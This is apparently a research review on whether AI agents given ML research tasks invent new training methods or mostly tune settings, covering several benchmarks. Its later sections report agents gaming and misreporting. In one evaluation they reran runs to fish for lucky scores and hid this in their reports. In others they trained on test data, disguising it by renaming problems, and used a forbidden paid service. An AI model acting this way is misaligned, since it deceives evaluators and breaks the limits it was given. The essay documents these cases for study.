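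A day of free editing gained Opus no more than a good search over 14 constants. Ferreira and colleagues compared scores and did not classify the edits, so the tie does not show whether Opus reached 0.977 by tuning the same constants or by writing new code. Tuning is more likely, because He and colleagues found that most of the edits accepted in a similar loop changed the learning rate or AdamW settings. The prompt also discouraged ambitious additions by describing a small gain from deleting code as better than a large gain from adding complexity.

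The tuners had help, because the script's author had already put the important constants at the top of the file and the researchers supplied sensible ranges. Only six of the eleven kept edits in Karpathy's chart fall inside the tuners' search space. The space leaves out the position-encoding constant, the length of the short window and the initial scale factor, and its window-pattern options don't include the one the agent chose. An agent that reads the code can find such values without being given a list. This may be why the same Qwen model did much better when editing code (0.9814) than when choosing the 14 values (0.9904), where it hardly changed the starting configuration.

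Language models were poor at learning from a long record of trials. Both versions of LLAMBO could use earlier results, but about half or more of their runs still ran out of memory, a rate similar to that of random search. CMA-ES and TPE, which build a statistical model from past trials, avoided most of these failures.

### Centaur: a tuner with occasional advice

Centaur tries to combine the strengths of CMA-ES and a language model. CMA-ES proposes values for every trial. On 30% of trials, the language model receives the proposal, the centre, size and shape of the distribution CMA-ES samples from, the five best configurations and the last 20 trials. The model can override the proposal, and nearly always does. CMA-ES learns from the result either way.

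In one trial, CMA-ES proposed long attention windows in every layer and a batch of 133,143 tokens. The language model changed this to short windows and 131,072 tokens, a power of two, which suits the hardware better. It also raised one of the learning rates. The revised settings achieved a new best score for that run. CMA-ES can only learn through trials that long windows use more memory, while the language model's training data already included this information.

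Centaur with Opus has the best average in the table, about two standard errors better than TPE. Its advantage over Centaur with smaller language models is less clear. With a 0.8-billion-weight model making 10% of the proposals, Centaur scored 0.9744 over two seeds, almost the same as with Opus making 30%. When the 27-billion-weight Qwen model made 80% of the proposals, the score worsened to 0.9902. In one run that Ferreira and colleagues examined, the language model made 88 of the 275 proposals and 6 of the 24 improvements, so its proposals succeeded slightly less often than those of CMA-ES.

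Centaur changes only the 14 constants, so the best result in the study came from settings and simple architecture choices, without any new code in train.py.

### Does architecture explain 94% of the results?

A much larger study appears to point the other way. Li (2026), in *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning*, analysed 10,469 experiments by two agents, one using Claude Opus and the other Gemini 2.5 Pro. The agents spent 27 days building classifiers to detect collisions in dashcam videos. Li concludes that architecture explains 94% of the variance in performance and hyperparameters only 6%. Li also develops Orze, the software that ran the experiments, and so has an interest in showing that its agents do more than tune hyperparameters.

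Each classifier starts with a backbone, a pretrained network that turns video frames into numbers and does not change during training. A smaller network, the encoder, then combines the frames. The agents chose from six backbones, five encoders, four ways of pooling the frames and three losses, along with training settings. These options allow 108,000 combinations, not counting settings that vary continuously.

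Li grouped 838 experiments by backbone and encoder and calculated

η² = variation between groups / total variation

which came to 0.94. This measures how much the scores differ between architectures, not how often the agents changed the architecture. Suppose an agent runs 100 experiments. The first 10 use a weak backbone and score about 0.55. The other 90 use a strong backbone and score about 0.90. Within each group, only the settings vary, and they spread the scores with a standard deviation of 0.02. The variance between the groups is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.35², or about 0.011, and the variance within them is 0.0004. Architecture then explains about 96% of the variance, although the agent changed the backbone once and the settings dozens of times.

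The real scores had a similar gap. Li reports 0.556 for the image backbone DINOv3-B and about 0.9 for the best configurations with V-JEPA 2, a backbone pretrained on video. The 94% also depends on how many experiments are in each group. When Li drew ten experiments from each group, the figure dropped to 50%. Among experiments that used V-JEPA 2, the choice of encoder explained 3.5%.

Li repeated the analysis on collision videos from another source, using random configurations instead of ones chosen by agents, and architecture explained 75% of the variance. A high percentage can therefore come from the available options and the task alone. Picking the right backbone from a list of six does not take a sophisticated search either, since twenty random picks would miss any given backbone only about 3% of the time. The agents spent the first ten days on image backbones before they tried V-JEPA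 2.

The software also handled some of the tuning. In each cycle, an agent proposed three to five configurations, and a separate module varied the settings of the promising ones. These sweeps made up 7.6% of the completed experiments but 13% of the best 100. The agents once went outside the available options by proposing to join the outputs of three backbones, and the best version of that design ranked tenth.

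Bug fixes account for much of the improvement over the full campaign. Between 25 and 27 February, the best average precision rose from 0.8478 to 0.9245 alongside four fixes. (Average precision measures how well a classifier ranks collisions above other clips, and 1 is perfect.) One bug had caused the training code to ignore the configured focal loss, and another had forced the same pooling method on every model. Before the fixes, an agent could select a different loss or pooling method without changing the model, so a log of proposed changes could list changes that never took effect. Li estimates that silent errors of this kind affected about 8,975 experiments before people found them.

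The reported scores also conflict. Li gives 0.9245 as the campaign's best average precision, but in the comparison of search methods, the agents reach 0.9852 after 50 experiments and 0.9901 after 500, and random configurations reach 0.9648. These scores cannot all come from the same validation set with the same scoring. A different data split might explain the discrepancy, but it is unclear from the paper how the agents' apparent lead over random search relates to the headline result.

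In Li's data, the choice of backbone mattered much more than the settings on this task. But this doesn't show that the agents mostly changed architecture, and choosing a pretrained backbone from a list is much more limited than designing one.

### Speedruns: agents against a public record

The nanoGPT speedrun, the competition behind modded-nanogpt, allows a more direct comparison with people. Contestants train a language model of 124 million weights to a fixed validation loss on eight H100 processors, and the fastest code wins. METR (2026) examined all 77 records from May 2024 to March 2026, which cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes.

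People mostly made progress with known methods too. METR estimates that techniques taken directly from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times faster, adapted techniques 3.0 times and new inventions 1.6 times. These factors multiply. The inventions include Muon, an optimizer that adjusts each update matrix so that a few directions don't dominate it. Developers of much larger models, such as Kimi K2, later adopted Muon.

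*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* turns this history into 19 tasks. The agent gets the code of one record and tries to reproduce the speedup of the next, with or without a hint, which may be pseudocode or a description written like a research paper. A hint largely determines which part of the system to change, so tasks with hints test whether an agent can implement an idea rather than come up with it. In a related test, according to Backlist's *NanoGPT-Bench* entry, Codex, Claude Code and autoresearch mostly tuned hyperparameters and recovered 9.3% of the progress people had made.

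Agents have also set new records. METR lists four up to April 2026, each credited jointly to an agent and a person. In May, Prime Intellect, a company that trains models, reported another in a separate optimizer track, which counts training steps instead of time. *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes that record.

| Agent | What changed | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| Hiverge | Training across several processors; gates on connections that skip layers | Systems and architecture |
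| Locus | Merged the steps of the loss calculation into one faster kernel | Systems |
| Aster | Improved how kernels access memory | Systems |
| Station | Higher minimum learning rate; shorter text sequences early in training | Settings |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | Combined several optimizers; adjusted schedules and weight decay | Learning rule and settings |

METR rates the first four as shallow or moderate and finds them similar to recent human contributions. The records do not show how much the agents did alone, because people worked with them and failed attempts are not public. Station also found that compiled code had been ignoring the attention-window setting for months, the same type of bug as Li's.

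The last record differs from the others because the optimizer track fixes the model, data and architecture, so contestants can change only the optimizer, the schedules, the initial weights and some other settings. Prime Intellect let Codex and Claude Code work on this track for two weeks, with about 100 human interventions. After roughly 10,000 runs, Claude Code's entry needed 2,930 training steps, compared with 2,990 for the best human entry.

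These agents did change the update rule. One of the methods they tried, NorMuon, rescales the update after Muon's adjustment, and a close relative, MuonEq, rescales it before. But both had public predecessors, and Contra-Muon, an important part of the final record, came from a contestant's public submission. When Prime Intellect ran a version in which every idea had to pass a novelty check, neither agent beat the baseline.

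Agents can also reject a good optimizer because they test it at an unsuitable learning rate. When they tried a new optimizer, they sometimes kept the learning rate chosen for the old one. Prime Intellect suspects that they dropped an existing optimizer called SOAP too early for this reason. In a later session, both agents' best solutions used SOAP on part of the network.

In a follow-up, *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, Prime Intellect removed internet access and tested 18 language models in 153 runs. The best model, Claude Fable 5, cut the number of steps from 3,290 to 2,726; the human record was 2,600. The winning changes were again to the optimizer and its schedules, and all resembled published methods. GPT-5.5 reached only 3,234 steps, compared with 2,950 in the earlier experiment, when it had internet access. Its run was much shorter this time, but losing access to other people's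 ideas probably explains part of the difference.

Almost all the models found similar ideas, and the better ones tested them more carefully. They repeated borderline experiments with several seeds, removed parts that no longer helped, and returned to rejected ideas after the rest of the code had changed. Fable 5 also tried pairs of changes that improved training together, although each made it worse on its own and the basic autoresearch loop would have discarded both.

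## When told to improve a training algorithm, do agents change how the model learns?

A five-minute training script leaves little room for new ideas about learning, and speedrun rules limit what an agent may edit. Chi and colleagues designed AI4AI-Bench, released in August 2026, as a broader test. The agent gets a complete research project and can change anything except the final measurement, and the researchers then examine its edits.

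### Ten research projects with a hidden final test

The benchmark has ten research repositories, each with its own training algorithm and starting model. The agent has four hours to edit the code on one B300, a recent Nvidia graphics processor. It submits only source code, so any weights it trained in that time are discarded. During a clean rerun of up to twelve hours, the submitted code saves copies of the model, called checkpoints. The hidden evaluator scores the last three checkpoints, and the best score counts.

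In one task, the proxy metric uses a different maths test from the final metric. In another, it uses 512 of the final metric's 2,985 test pairs.

Chi and colleagues compare each submission with the repository's original code, run on the same processor with the same time limit. PostTrainBench, a related benchmark, compares agents' models with official releases, which an agent can match by assembling better data. The table shows the original result on each task and the best of 29 submissions.

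| Task | Metric | Original | Best submission | Score of the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on coding problems | New problems solved | 12.7% | 13.8% | 0.111 |
| Reinforcement learning on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle | Puzzles solved | 17.0% | 100% | 1.000 |
| Distillation, or learning from a teacher model's outputs | Maths questions answered | 43.6% | 44.9% | 0.121 |
| Training a reward model on human preferences | Pairs ranked correctly | 74.9% | 77.1% | 0.179 |
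| Preference training with DPO | Instructions followed exactly | 42.4% | 62.2% | 0.409 |
| Reinforcement learning for an image generator | Aesthetic score | 5.84 | 17.7 | 0.714 |
| Unlearning selected facts | Balance of forgetting and usefulness | 0.887 | 1.03 | 0.207 |
| Generating molecules | Loss on new molecules (lower is better) | 65.8 | 63.7 | 0.129 |
| Averaging 72 image classifiers | Images classified correctly | 68.6% | 70.1% | 0.143 |
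| Pruning a language model | Perplexity (lower is better) | 53.4 | 13.0 | 0.420 |

### How the scoring works

The metrics have different units, so Chi and colleagues convert each one to a common scale. A model with no useful information scores 0, the original algorithm 0.1 and a perfect result 1. For a submission that beats the original, the formula is

score = 0.1 + 0.9 × (φ(x) − φ(b)) / (φ(x*) − φ(b))

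where x is the submission's result, b the original result and x* the best possible value. The function φ puts the metric on a suitable scale. For percentages, it leaves the number unchanged. Submissions that do worse than the original get between 0 and 0.1 by a similar formula.

The pruning task needs a different φ. Pruning sets some of a model's weights to zero, here about 70% of them in a language model with 6.7 billion weights. Perplexity measures how uncertain the pruned model is about the next token. A perplexity of 1 means perfect prediction, and a perplexity of 53.4 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between about 53 equally likely tokens. Because perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, φ is minus the logarithm of perplexity.

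Suppose a submission lowers the perplexity from 53.4 to 16.2. The loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity, falls from 3.98 to 2.79, and a perfect perplexity of 1 would give a loss of 0. The submission has therefore removed 30% of the loss, and its score is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.30 = 0.37. Measured in perplexity instead, the same improvement would be 71% of the possible reduction.

No language model could reach a perplexity of 1, because real text is not fully predictable. Perfect results are unattainable on several other tasks too, so low scores do not necessarily mean that the agents missed large improvements.

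Six language models made 290 attempts using the Codex and Claude Code scaffolds, most of them at several levels of reasoning effort. The average score was 0.166. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average, 0.250, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with 0.191. In 124 attempts the score was below 0.1, which means that submitting the original code would have scored higher. This comparison with the original code does not depend on which result counts as perfect.

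Sokoban and pruning account for much of the average score. Published scores average about 0.34 and 0.33 on those two tasks, but only about 0.12 on the other eight. On five tasks, no submission scored above 0.18, whatever the agent had changed.

### What the submissions changed

Chi and colleagues had a separate language model read each submission and sort its changes into eight families. Four concern how the run goes:

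- how long training lasts and how often it saves
- the hyperparameters
- which checkpoint to keep
- how many trainable weights to add, and where

The other four concern how the model learns:

- the loss
- the supervision, meaning a training signal that the original procedure lacked
- the update rule
- the data

A submission can belong to several families, and the average was about three.

The analysis covers 280 submissions, all except those from the model Kimi K3. The labelling model identified no classifiable change in 17 of them. Of the remaining 263 submissions, 141 changed only how the run goes, and 122 changed how the model learns. The loss changed in 87 submissions, the supervision in 66 and the data in 21.

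Nearly all the submissions (253) changed how long training ran or how often it saved. The instructions largely explain this. Chi and colleagues print the full instructions for the Sokoban task, and about 70% of the text is the same for all ten tasks. The instructions require code that makes real use of the twelve hours, but the original Sokoban training finishes in about 46 minutes. An agent that follows the instructions has to lengthen the run, so the change is weak evidence of its preferences.

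The wording of the instructions may also have affected how many agents kept the original learning procedure. According to Chi and colleagues, the task statement explicitly calls for a better training algorithm. But the Sokoban instructions open with a request for a better model, and they describe the original algorithm as a reference method that the agent may replace. They list objectives and update rules among the parts the agent may change, but an agent that tuned the settings was still doing what the opening line requested.

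The figure of 122 also depends on counting new data and new supervision as changes to learning. If only changes to the objective and the update rule count, the number is between 87 and 122, or 33% to 46% of the classified submissions. A single language model assigned all the labels, so a consistent mistake would affect every count.

### Did changing the learning procedure raise the scores?

Submissions that changed how the model learns averaged 0.226, and the rest averaged 0.126. The difference has a standard error of 0.022, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But nobody randomly assigned agents to make such changes, and the two groups differ in other ways.

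The stronger systems changed the learning procedure more often, and they might have scored higher with any kind of edit. Chi and colleagues partly control for this difference in ability by comparing submissions from the same language model. For four of the five models, the submissions that changed the learning procedure still had a higher average score.

The gap between learning changes and other submissions also depends on which tasks are included. On Sokoban, the submissions with perfect scores replaced reinforcement learning with imitation of optimal moves, which raised the average for learning changes. Without Sokoban, that average falls to 0.182, while the average for the other submissions hardly changes, at 0.128, so the gap shrinks from 0.100 to 0.054.

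Pruning could distort the comparison in the same way. A typical pruning submission scored about 0.33, while the best coding submission scored 0.111. If agents changed the learning procedure more often in pruning than in coding, those changes would look better on average even if they made no difference within either task. Comparing submissions within each task would remove this problem.

A high score may also reflect a weakness in the metric. In the image task, the same fixed scoring model provides both the training reward and the final metric. The best submission tripled the aesthetic score, but an image generator can learn to raise its score without making images that people would prefer.

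### Pruning and averaging in detail

The original pruning procedure scores the weights, removes the least useful ones in a single pass and stops. One submission replaced it with three stages. The first used a different rule to choose which weights to keep and how to adjust them. The second trained each layer of the pruned model to reproduce the outputs of the same layer in the full model. The third trained the whole pruned model for 666 steps with AdamW to imitate the full model, keeping the removed weights at zero.

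This lowered the perplexity from 53.4 to just over 13. An early version had scored 572, which the agent traced to a bug. While deciding how many weights to remove from each layer, its code had overwritten the first layer's input with data from the last layer. The agent could tell that the idea was sound and the implementation was faulty, whereas a loop that used only the score would have discarded the idea.

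The submission does change how the model learns, because the original procedure involved no learning. This makes it hard to compare with an improved loss or update rule. The submission used hours of training that the rules allowed but the original did not need, so some of the gain may come from training the pruned model at all, rather than from how it was trained. A single perplexity for the whole pipeline does not show how much each stage contributed.

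In the averaging task, the original code combines 72 image classifiers by taking the plain average of their weights. One agent first loaded all the models into the graphics processor's memory as one large matrix, which cut the time to test an alternative combination from about 190 seconds to 0.38 seconds.

It used this tool to compare five methods on the proxy. The plain average classified 68.80% of the images correctly, the best single model 69.35%, and an average of the most accurate models 69.45%. A greedy method, which adds models one at a time and keeps those that help, reached 70.25%. Learning each model's weight by gradient descent gave 70.20%, which is one fewer correct image out of the proxy's 2,000.

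Here a systems change made it practical to search for a better algorithm. The agent didn't need to invent anything, because greedy averaging was already known. Chi and colleagues note that in both cases the agent built a way to measure or diagnose the problem before choosing a solution, which few of the 263 submissions did.

### The effect of reasoning effort

Agents changed the learning procedure more often when they could reason for longer. The share of submissions that changed it was 8% at the lowest effort setting, 39% at low, 33% at medium, 49% at high, and 65% and 64% at the top two settings. The average score rose from 0.094 at the lowest setting to 0.196 at the highest.

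Chi and colleagues interpret this as a greater willingness to attempt changes that pay off. But in Codex, the only scaffold with the lowest effort setting, higher effort also raised the typical number of evaluations in four hours from 4 to 16 and the typical edit from 18 lines to 246. Agents at higher effort also failed less often to deliver a usable model. Higher scores could therefore come from more testing and fewer failures as well as from bolder ideas.

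Sokoban again makes a large difference. For the three GPT-5.6 models in Codex, the average score rose from 0.094 to 0.204. With Sokoban excluded from the published scores, it rose from 0.097 to 0.153, about half as much. Claude Opus 5 scored lower with maximum effort than with low effort (0.225 against 0.272) because the share of Sokoban puzzles it solved fell from 100% to 23%. On the other nine tasks, its average rose from 0.191 to 0.231. Each system attempted each task once at each effort level, so luck could easily account for differences of this size.

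The four-hour limit may also discourage ambitious edits. In *InnovatorBench*, a set of 20 research tasks that includes designing losses and rewards, agents took more than 11 hours to reach their best performance. Models such as GPT-5 and Claude 4 struggled with algorithm tasks in which small mistakes break the training. An agent that has four hours, and needs some of them for test runs, has good reason to prefer changes that are likely to work the first time.

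### FML-bench: mostly algorithmic changes

The February 2026 version of FML-bench produced nearly the opposite pattern. Zou and colleagues gave agents eight research problems, each with a well-known method as the starting point. One problem is to protect a classifier against attacks that reveal which examples it trained on, and another is to learn new classes of digits without forgetting earlier ones.

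The experiment covered five combinations of agent and model: The AI Scientist and AIDE, each with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.1. Taking the best result from each combination on each of eight problems would give 40 results, but AIDE failed to beat the starting method in four cases. The table classifies the remaining 36, along with the worst result from each combination on each problem.

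| Kind of change | Best results | Worst results |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | 25 | 18 |
| Structure of the network | 5 | 10 |
| Data processing | 4 | 0 |
| Parameter settings | 2 | 6 |
| Faulty implementation | 0 | 6 |

Algorithmic changes produced most of the best results but were also the largest group among the worst. One likely reason is that a new algorithm can change a score a lot in either direction, while a new setting usually changes it only slightly. If so, algorithmic changes would dominate both extremes even if settings changes helped more often. The table omits the attempts in between, so it does not give a success rate for either kind of change.

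The counts for each agent are small. Of Claude Code's eight best results, three were algorithmic changes, three were structural changes and two were settings changes. It also tended to stop early, completing an average of 7% of its 100 steps.

The wording of the instructions probably contributed to the difference from AI4AI-Bench. Zou and colleagues cast the agent as an ambitious PhD student. For the problem of generalising to new data, they told it to improve the algorithm and allowed it to "propose entirely new algorithms". They also chose classic starting methods with clear scope for improvement, so an agent can make progress by replacing an old method with a newer published one.

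Some of the best results are also questionable. On the privacy problem, the metric is the probability that an attacker ranks a random training example above a random example from outside the training set. The ideal is 0.5, the same as random guessing. The AI Scientist with Gemini lowered it from 0.811 to 0.175, and Zou and colleagues count this as the best result. But an attacker who reversed every ranking would be right 82.5% of the time, slightly more often than the original 81.1%.

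New code also doesn't always change how the model learns. For example, AIDE sometimes added components that the rest of the program never used.

### MLS-Bench: removing the easier ways to raise a score

People who classify edits afterwards can disagree about what counts as a new method. *MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is instead designed to block ways of improving the score without a new method. Its 140 tasks cover 12 areas, including language models, robotics and optimisation. In each task, the agent has to improve a single component, such as the loss or the optimiser, and may edit only that component's code.

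Agents can change settings that belong to the method itself, such as the learning-rate schedule in an optimizer task, but not settings that all methods share, such as the batch size and the number of passes through the data. The evaluator also rejects models that exceed a size limit. Without this limit, some agents beat the best human method just by submitting a larger model.

The editable area must be just large enough to contain every strong known method for the problem. To check this, the researchers implemented at least three such methods within it and confirmed that each matched its published performance. The agent sees the full code of these methods and can take 20 actions, including at most three test runs.

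On each metric, the worst of the known methods scores 0 and the best scores 50. Every task has at least three test settings, such as different datasets or model sizes, and the task score is the geometric mean of the scores in those settings. This penalises methods that fail to transfer. A method that scores 70, 70 and 5 gets 29, although its ordinary average is 48. The best human method on each task averages 42.6 instead of 50 because different methods often win in different settings.

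| System | After the first test | Final submission |
|---|---|---|
| Best human method | – | 42.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28.1 | 36.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.5 | 34.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 19.5 | 27.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 18.1 | 26.3 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 16.5 | 23.2 |

An agent that resubmitted the best human method on every task would score about 42.6, more than any agent achieved. The shortfall therefore shows how hard it was for the agents to invent a replacement, not how well they can build a working system. The human methods are also the best of several and probably took much longer to develop than three test runs.

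Agents did best relative to people in optimisation and theory, which includes optimiser design. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 50.1 there, GPT-5.4 45.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 42.9, while the best human methods scored 41.3. Some of the agents' lead may come from tuning, since an agent can adjust any setting that belongs to its method. Chi and colleagues also object that the scores mix new learning algorithms with improvements in execution.

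Lyu and colleagues also compared a prompt that asked for scientific innovation with one that asked for engineering optimisation. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did about equally well with both. The other models did better when told to optimise, especially after several rounds. Asking for a new method can therefore lower the score, at least for weaker models.

Experts who read the submissions found that agents mostly recombined parts of the methods they had been shown and described the result as new. Truly new components were rare, and the agents seldom explained why a new component should help. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen 3.6 Plus mainly tuned hyperparameters and presented this as method discovery. Limiting what an agent can edit does not entirely prevent such tuning.

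Giving agents more freedom to plan their experiments did not solve the problem. On five language-model tasks, Lyu and colleagues let the agents divide a fixed computing budget between small and large trial runs. Only GPT-5.4 improved, and it used little of the budget. The researchers concluded that the models lacked the judgement to choose informative experiments.

### Do newer models choose better experiments?

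That conclusion already looks dated. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured how much computing a model needs to match the best human expert on eight open-ended research tasks. The model designs the experiments, a fixed coding agent implements them, and the model interprets the results. In October 2026, the strongest model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

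The kinds of changes agents make may also be shifting. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* describes agents trying to train a small image classifier as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 gained mostly by shortening training from 10.5 passes through the data to between 9 and 9.75. The stronger Claude Fable also changed the network's pooling and the systems code. Fable's changes go beyond tuning, but they affect the architecture and computation speed rather than the learning rule.

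Better experiments can help an agent find either a good setting or a good algorithm, so neither result shows that newer models can invent a learning method. Testing that would require a task whose answer the agent doesn't already know.

### InnovationEval: rediscovering a human method

The research organisation Epoch AI designed such a task around a recent paper on Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a post-training method in which a language model teaches itself using its previous mistakes. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the test, which measured whether agents could match the gain from SDPO. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had not seen the SDPO paper, had no internet access and started from a strong existing method. Each had 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time to develop a new technique, far more than agents had in AI4AI-Bench.

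Sol made a small improvement with a technique that seems to have come from earlier methods it had access to. On a generous reading, the technique achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it also made training considerably slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar training times and counted only the part of the technique that was within the rules, the figure fell to 15%. Fable 5's technique brought no real improvement.

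Both agents also repeated almost identical training runs and benefited from random variation. Suppose a method has no effect, and its scores across runs follow a roughly bell-shaped distribution with a standard deviation of one point. The best of ten runs will then be about 1.5 points above the average, so an agent that reports only that run will appear to have found an improvement.

The transcripts show that both agents recognised this. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Fable 5's final report mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them. Both reports described new mechanisms in detail, although the mechanisms contributed little. A person would have to examine the code and runs to find out what had changed and whether it had helped.

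Owen and Bye also tested two newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any model by building on a partial version of SDPO. It did not mention SDPO in its report, but it had searched the starting code for the name. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several poor results. It then presented another change as its main idea, though that change added little to its score.

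In a separate experiment, Fable 5 received the text of the SDPO paper. None of the models that knew about SDPO or could read about it matched the published result. These results come from one task based on one method, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other problems. But Fable 5 had a description of the method and still failed to reproduce its gain, so a lack of ideas cannot be the whole explanation.

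## How much of the agents' work goes into training data?

In AI4AI-Bench, agents started from a complete research project that already had a dataset, and only 8% of the classified submissions changed the training data. Agents given a raw language model and a benchmark to improve on, but no training code, put much of their effort into finding, cleaning and generating training examples.

### Why the examples matter so much

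The most common form of post-training is supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers. For a dataset D of prompts x and answers a, the loss is

L = −(1/|D|) Σ log p(a | x)

where p(a | x) is the probability that the model gives to the answer. The formula is the same for every dataset, so one trainer can produce very different models. Suppose 80% of the answers to maths questions in D put the result in a box and 20% don't. If q is the model's probability of using a box, the loss for that choice is −0.8 log q − 0.2 log(1 − q), which is lowest at q = 0.8. An agent that rewrites the other answers to use a box moves the lowest point to q = 1 without touching the loss or the settings.

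Such changes can make a large difference to a raw model, which has learned from a lot of text but had little practice at answering questions. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) points out that these models often fail because they write answers in the wrong format, not because they lack the knowledge. A competent agent can fix this fairly quickly with supervised fine-tuning.

### How an agent builds a dataset

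One of Rank and colleagues' logs shows most of the steps. Claude Opus 4.5 had ten hours to train Gemma-3-4B, a Google base model with four billion weights, to write Python functions for the coding benchmark HumanEval. The agent tested the model on 20 problems before training it, and the model solved none.

The agent then searched the web for public coding datasets and assembled 203,178 examples. Agents can also generate examples, for instance by having a language model solve new problems or repair bugs in a software project. Some generated answers will be wrong, so the agent has to filter them. *RSIBench-Data* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes filtering by running the code, keeping only maths answers on which several attempts agree, and deleting near-duplicates.

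The next step is to check the training data for overlap with the test, since a model that has memorised the test problems would score well without being better at programming. Opus 4.5 wrote a filter that dropped any example defining a function with one of more than 70 names from HumanEval. This catches exact copies but would miss renamed ones, such as those in another run, where Claude Opus 4.6 put HumanEval problems into its training data and added "_custom" to the function names.

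The agent also decides how much of each type of task to include, how difficult the examples should be, and whether to show recoveries from mistakes as well as flawless solutions. Opus 4.5 underestimated how long training the model would take, and its first run hit a time limit after nearly six hours, when it was 38% complete. The agent then cut the dataset to 20,000 examples, and the trained model solved 28.7% of 150 problems. When the agent changed both the data and a setting, training with two passes through 30,000 examples, the model solved 37.3%.

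Finally, the agent can read the model's failed answers, work out what the examples lack and build a better dataset.

### PostTrainBench: ten hours with a raw model

Rank and colleagues paired four base models (1.7 to 4 billion parameters) with seven benchmarks. For each pair, an agent gets ten hours on one H100 GPU and internet access, but no starter code or data. It may use any training method, but it may not train on test data, alter the evaluation or submit a different model.

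The table shows averages over the four models, in per cent. The few-shot column is for untrained models that see a few worked examples in the prompt. Claude Opus 4.6 was the best agent in the March 2026 version of the paper.

| Benchmark | Untrained | Untrained, few-shot | Trained by Claude Opus 4.6 | Official release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 1.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 29.2 |
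| ArenaHard (creative writing) | 1.3 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 70.2 |
| BFCL (calling software functions) | 1.5 | 1.7 | 75.9 | 85.0 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 8.5 | 22.6 | 25.5 | 36.2 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 20.4 | 45.0 | 41.0 | 87.0 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 9.5 | 19.1 | 18.8 | 43.3 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 12.8 | 31.5 | 24.7 | 71.5 |
| Weighted average | 7.5 | 18.1 | 23.2 | 51.1 |

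The agent tripled the average score of the untrained models, but putting a few examples in the prompt (few-shot prompting) would have achieved two-thirds of that gain without training. The agent's entire lead over few-shot prompting comes from the function-calling benchmark. On the other six benchmarks, its small gains and losses roughly cancel out.

Function calling requires the model to produce a request in an exact format, which suits supervised fine-tuning. Agents beat some official releases at this task. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma-3-4B to score 89%, while Google's own version scored 67%. But the agent could sacrifice every other ability, and Google's developers were training a general assistant.

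Scores on *PostTrainBench* have risen quickly. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, averaged 9.9%, and Opus 4.5 reached 17.1% two months later. The abstract of the paper's later conference version gives 27.9% for the best agent. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) reports that several groups have since raised scores by improving the scaffold. Two of these scaffolds concentrate on data. DataMaster keeps alternative datasets in a tree and records what the agent learned from each, while ANDES uses diagnostic reports to decide which examples to generate next.

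### Which methods and data the agents chose

Every agent relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning. Only Claude models tried reinforcement learning, using GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which samples several answers to each question and makes the better ones more likely. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used it in 33% of its tasks and Opus 4.6 in 3%, always after supervised fine-tuning. The agents tried DPO (direct preference optimization) only once.

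Agents mostly kept revising the same kind of training script. Opus 4.6 typically wrote three to eight versions per task, and sometimes more. Rank and colleagues conclude that agents treat the choice of method as settled and spend their effort on data and hyperparameters. Most of the data came from public collections, such as the Python exercises in MBPP.

This preference makes sense for weak models, because supervised fine-tuning can use every example from the start, while GRPO has no better answer to reinforce when all the sampled answers to a question are wrong. Suppose a model has a 1.7% chance of solving each problem, as the untrained models do on AIME, and the agent samples eight answers. All eight will be wrong about 87% of the time (0.983⁸), so most of the computing power will go to answers that don't improve the model.

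### Training on the test

Rank and colleagues had a language model check the agents' code for rule-breaking. In an extended evaluation, it flagged 23 cases of contamination across five agents. Claude Opus 4.6 had the most, with 12 flags in 84 runs. Eight of those flags were on HumanEval.

In one blatant violation, MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 GPQA questions and repeated them ten times, writing in a code comment that this was to overfit to GPQA. Opus 4.6's violations were subtler. It looked up which function-calling tests its model had failed and generated examples to match them. It also used a public dataset that happened to contain problems derived from HumanEval, a kind of contamination that is hard to detect. Kimi K2.5 once gave up on training and submitted the official version of Qwen3-1.7B, which it acknowledged in a note in its script.

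Agents also broke rules about where data could come from. GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted early in one run that it was not allowed to generate examples through OpenAI's paid service. About four and a half hours later, after several failed training runs, it used the service to generate them anyway. Rank and colleagues suspect that the rule was no longer in the text the agent could see.

A run flagged for cheating receives the untrained model's score, so cheating raises an agent's average only if it goes undetected. GPT-5.1 Codex Max, the agent with the 89% result on function calling, repeatedly trained on that benchmark's test data in other runs. The dataset's public files label the test questions "train", and the agent often did not realize they were test questions. The 89% presumably comes from a run that passed the check, but it deserves more caution than the other scores.

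### Do agents use reinforcement learning when the task calls for it?

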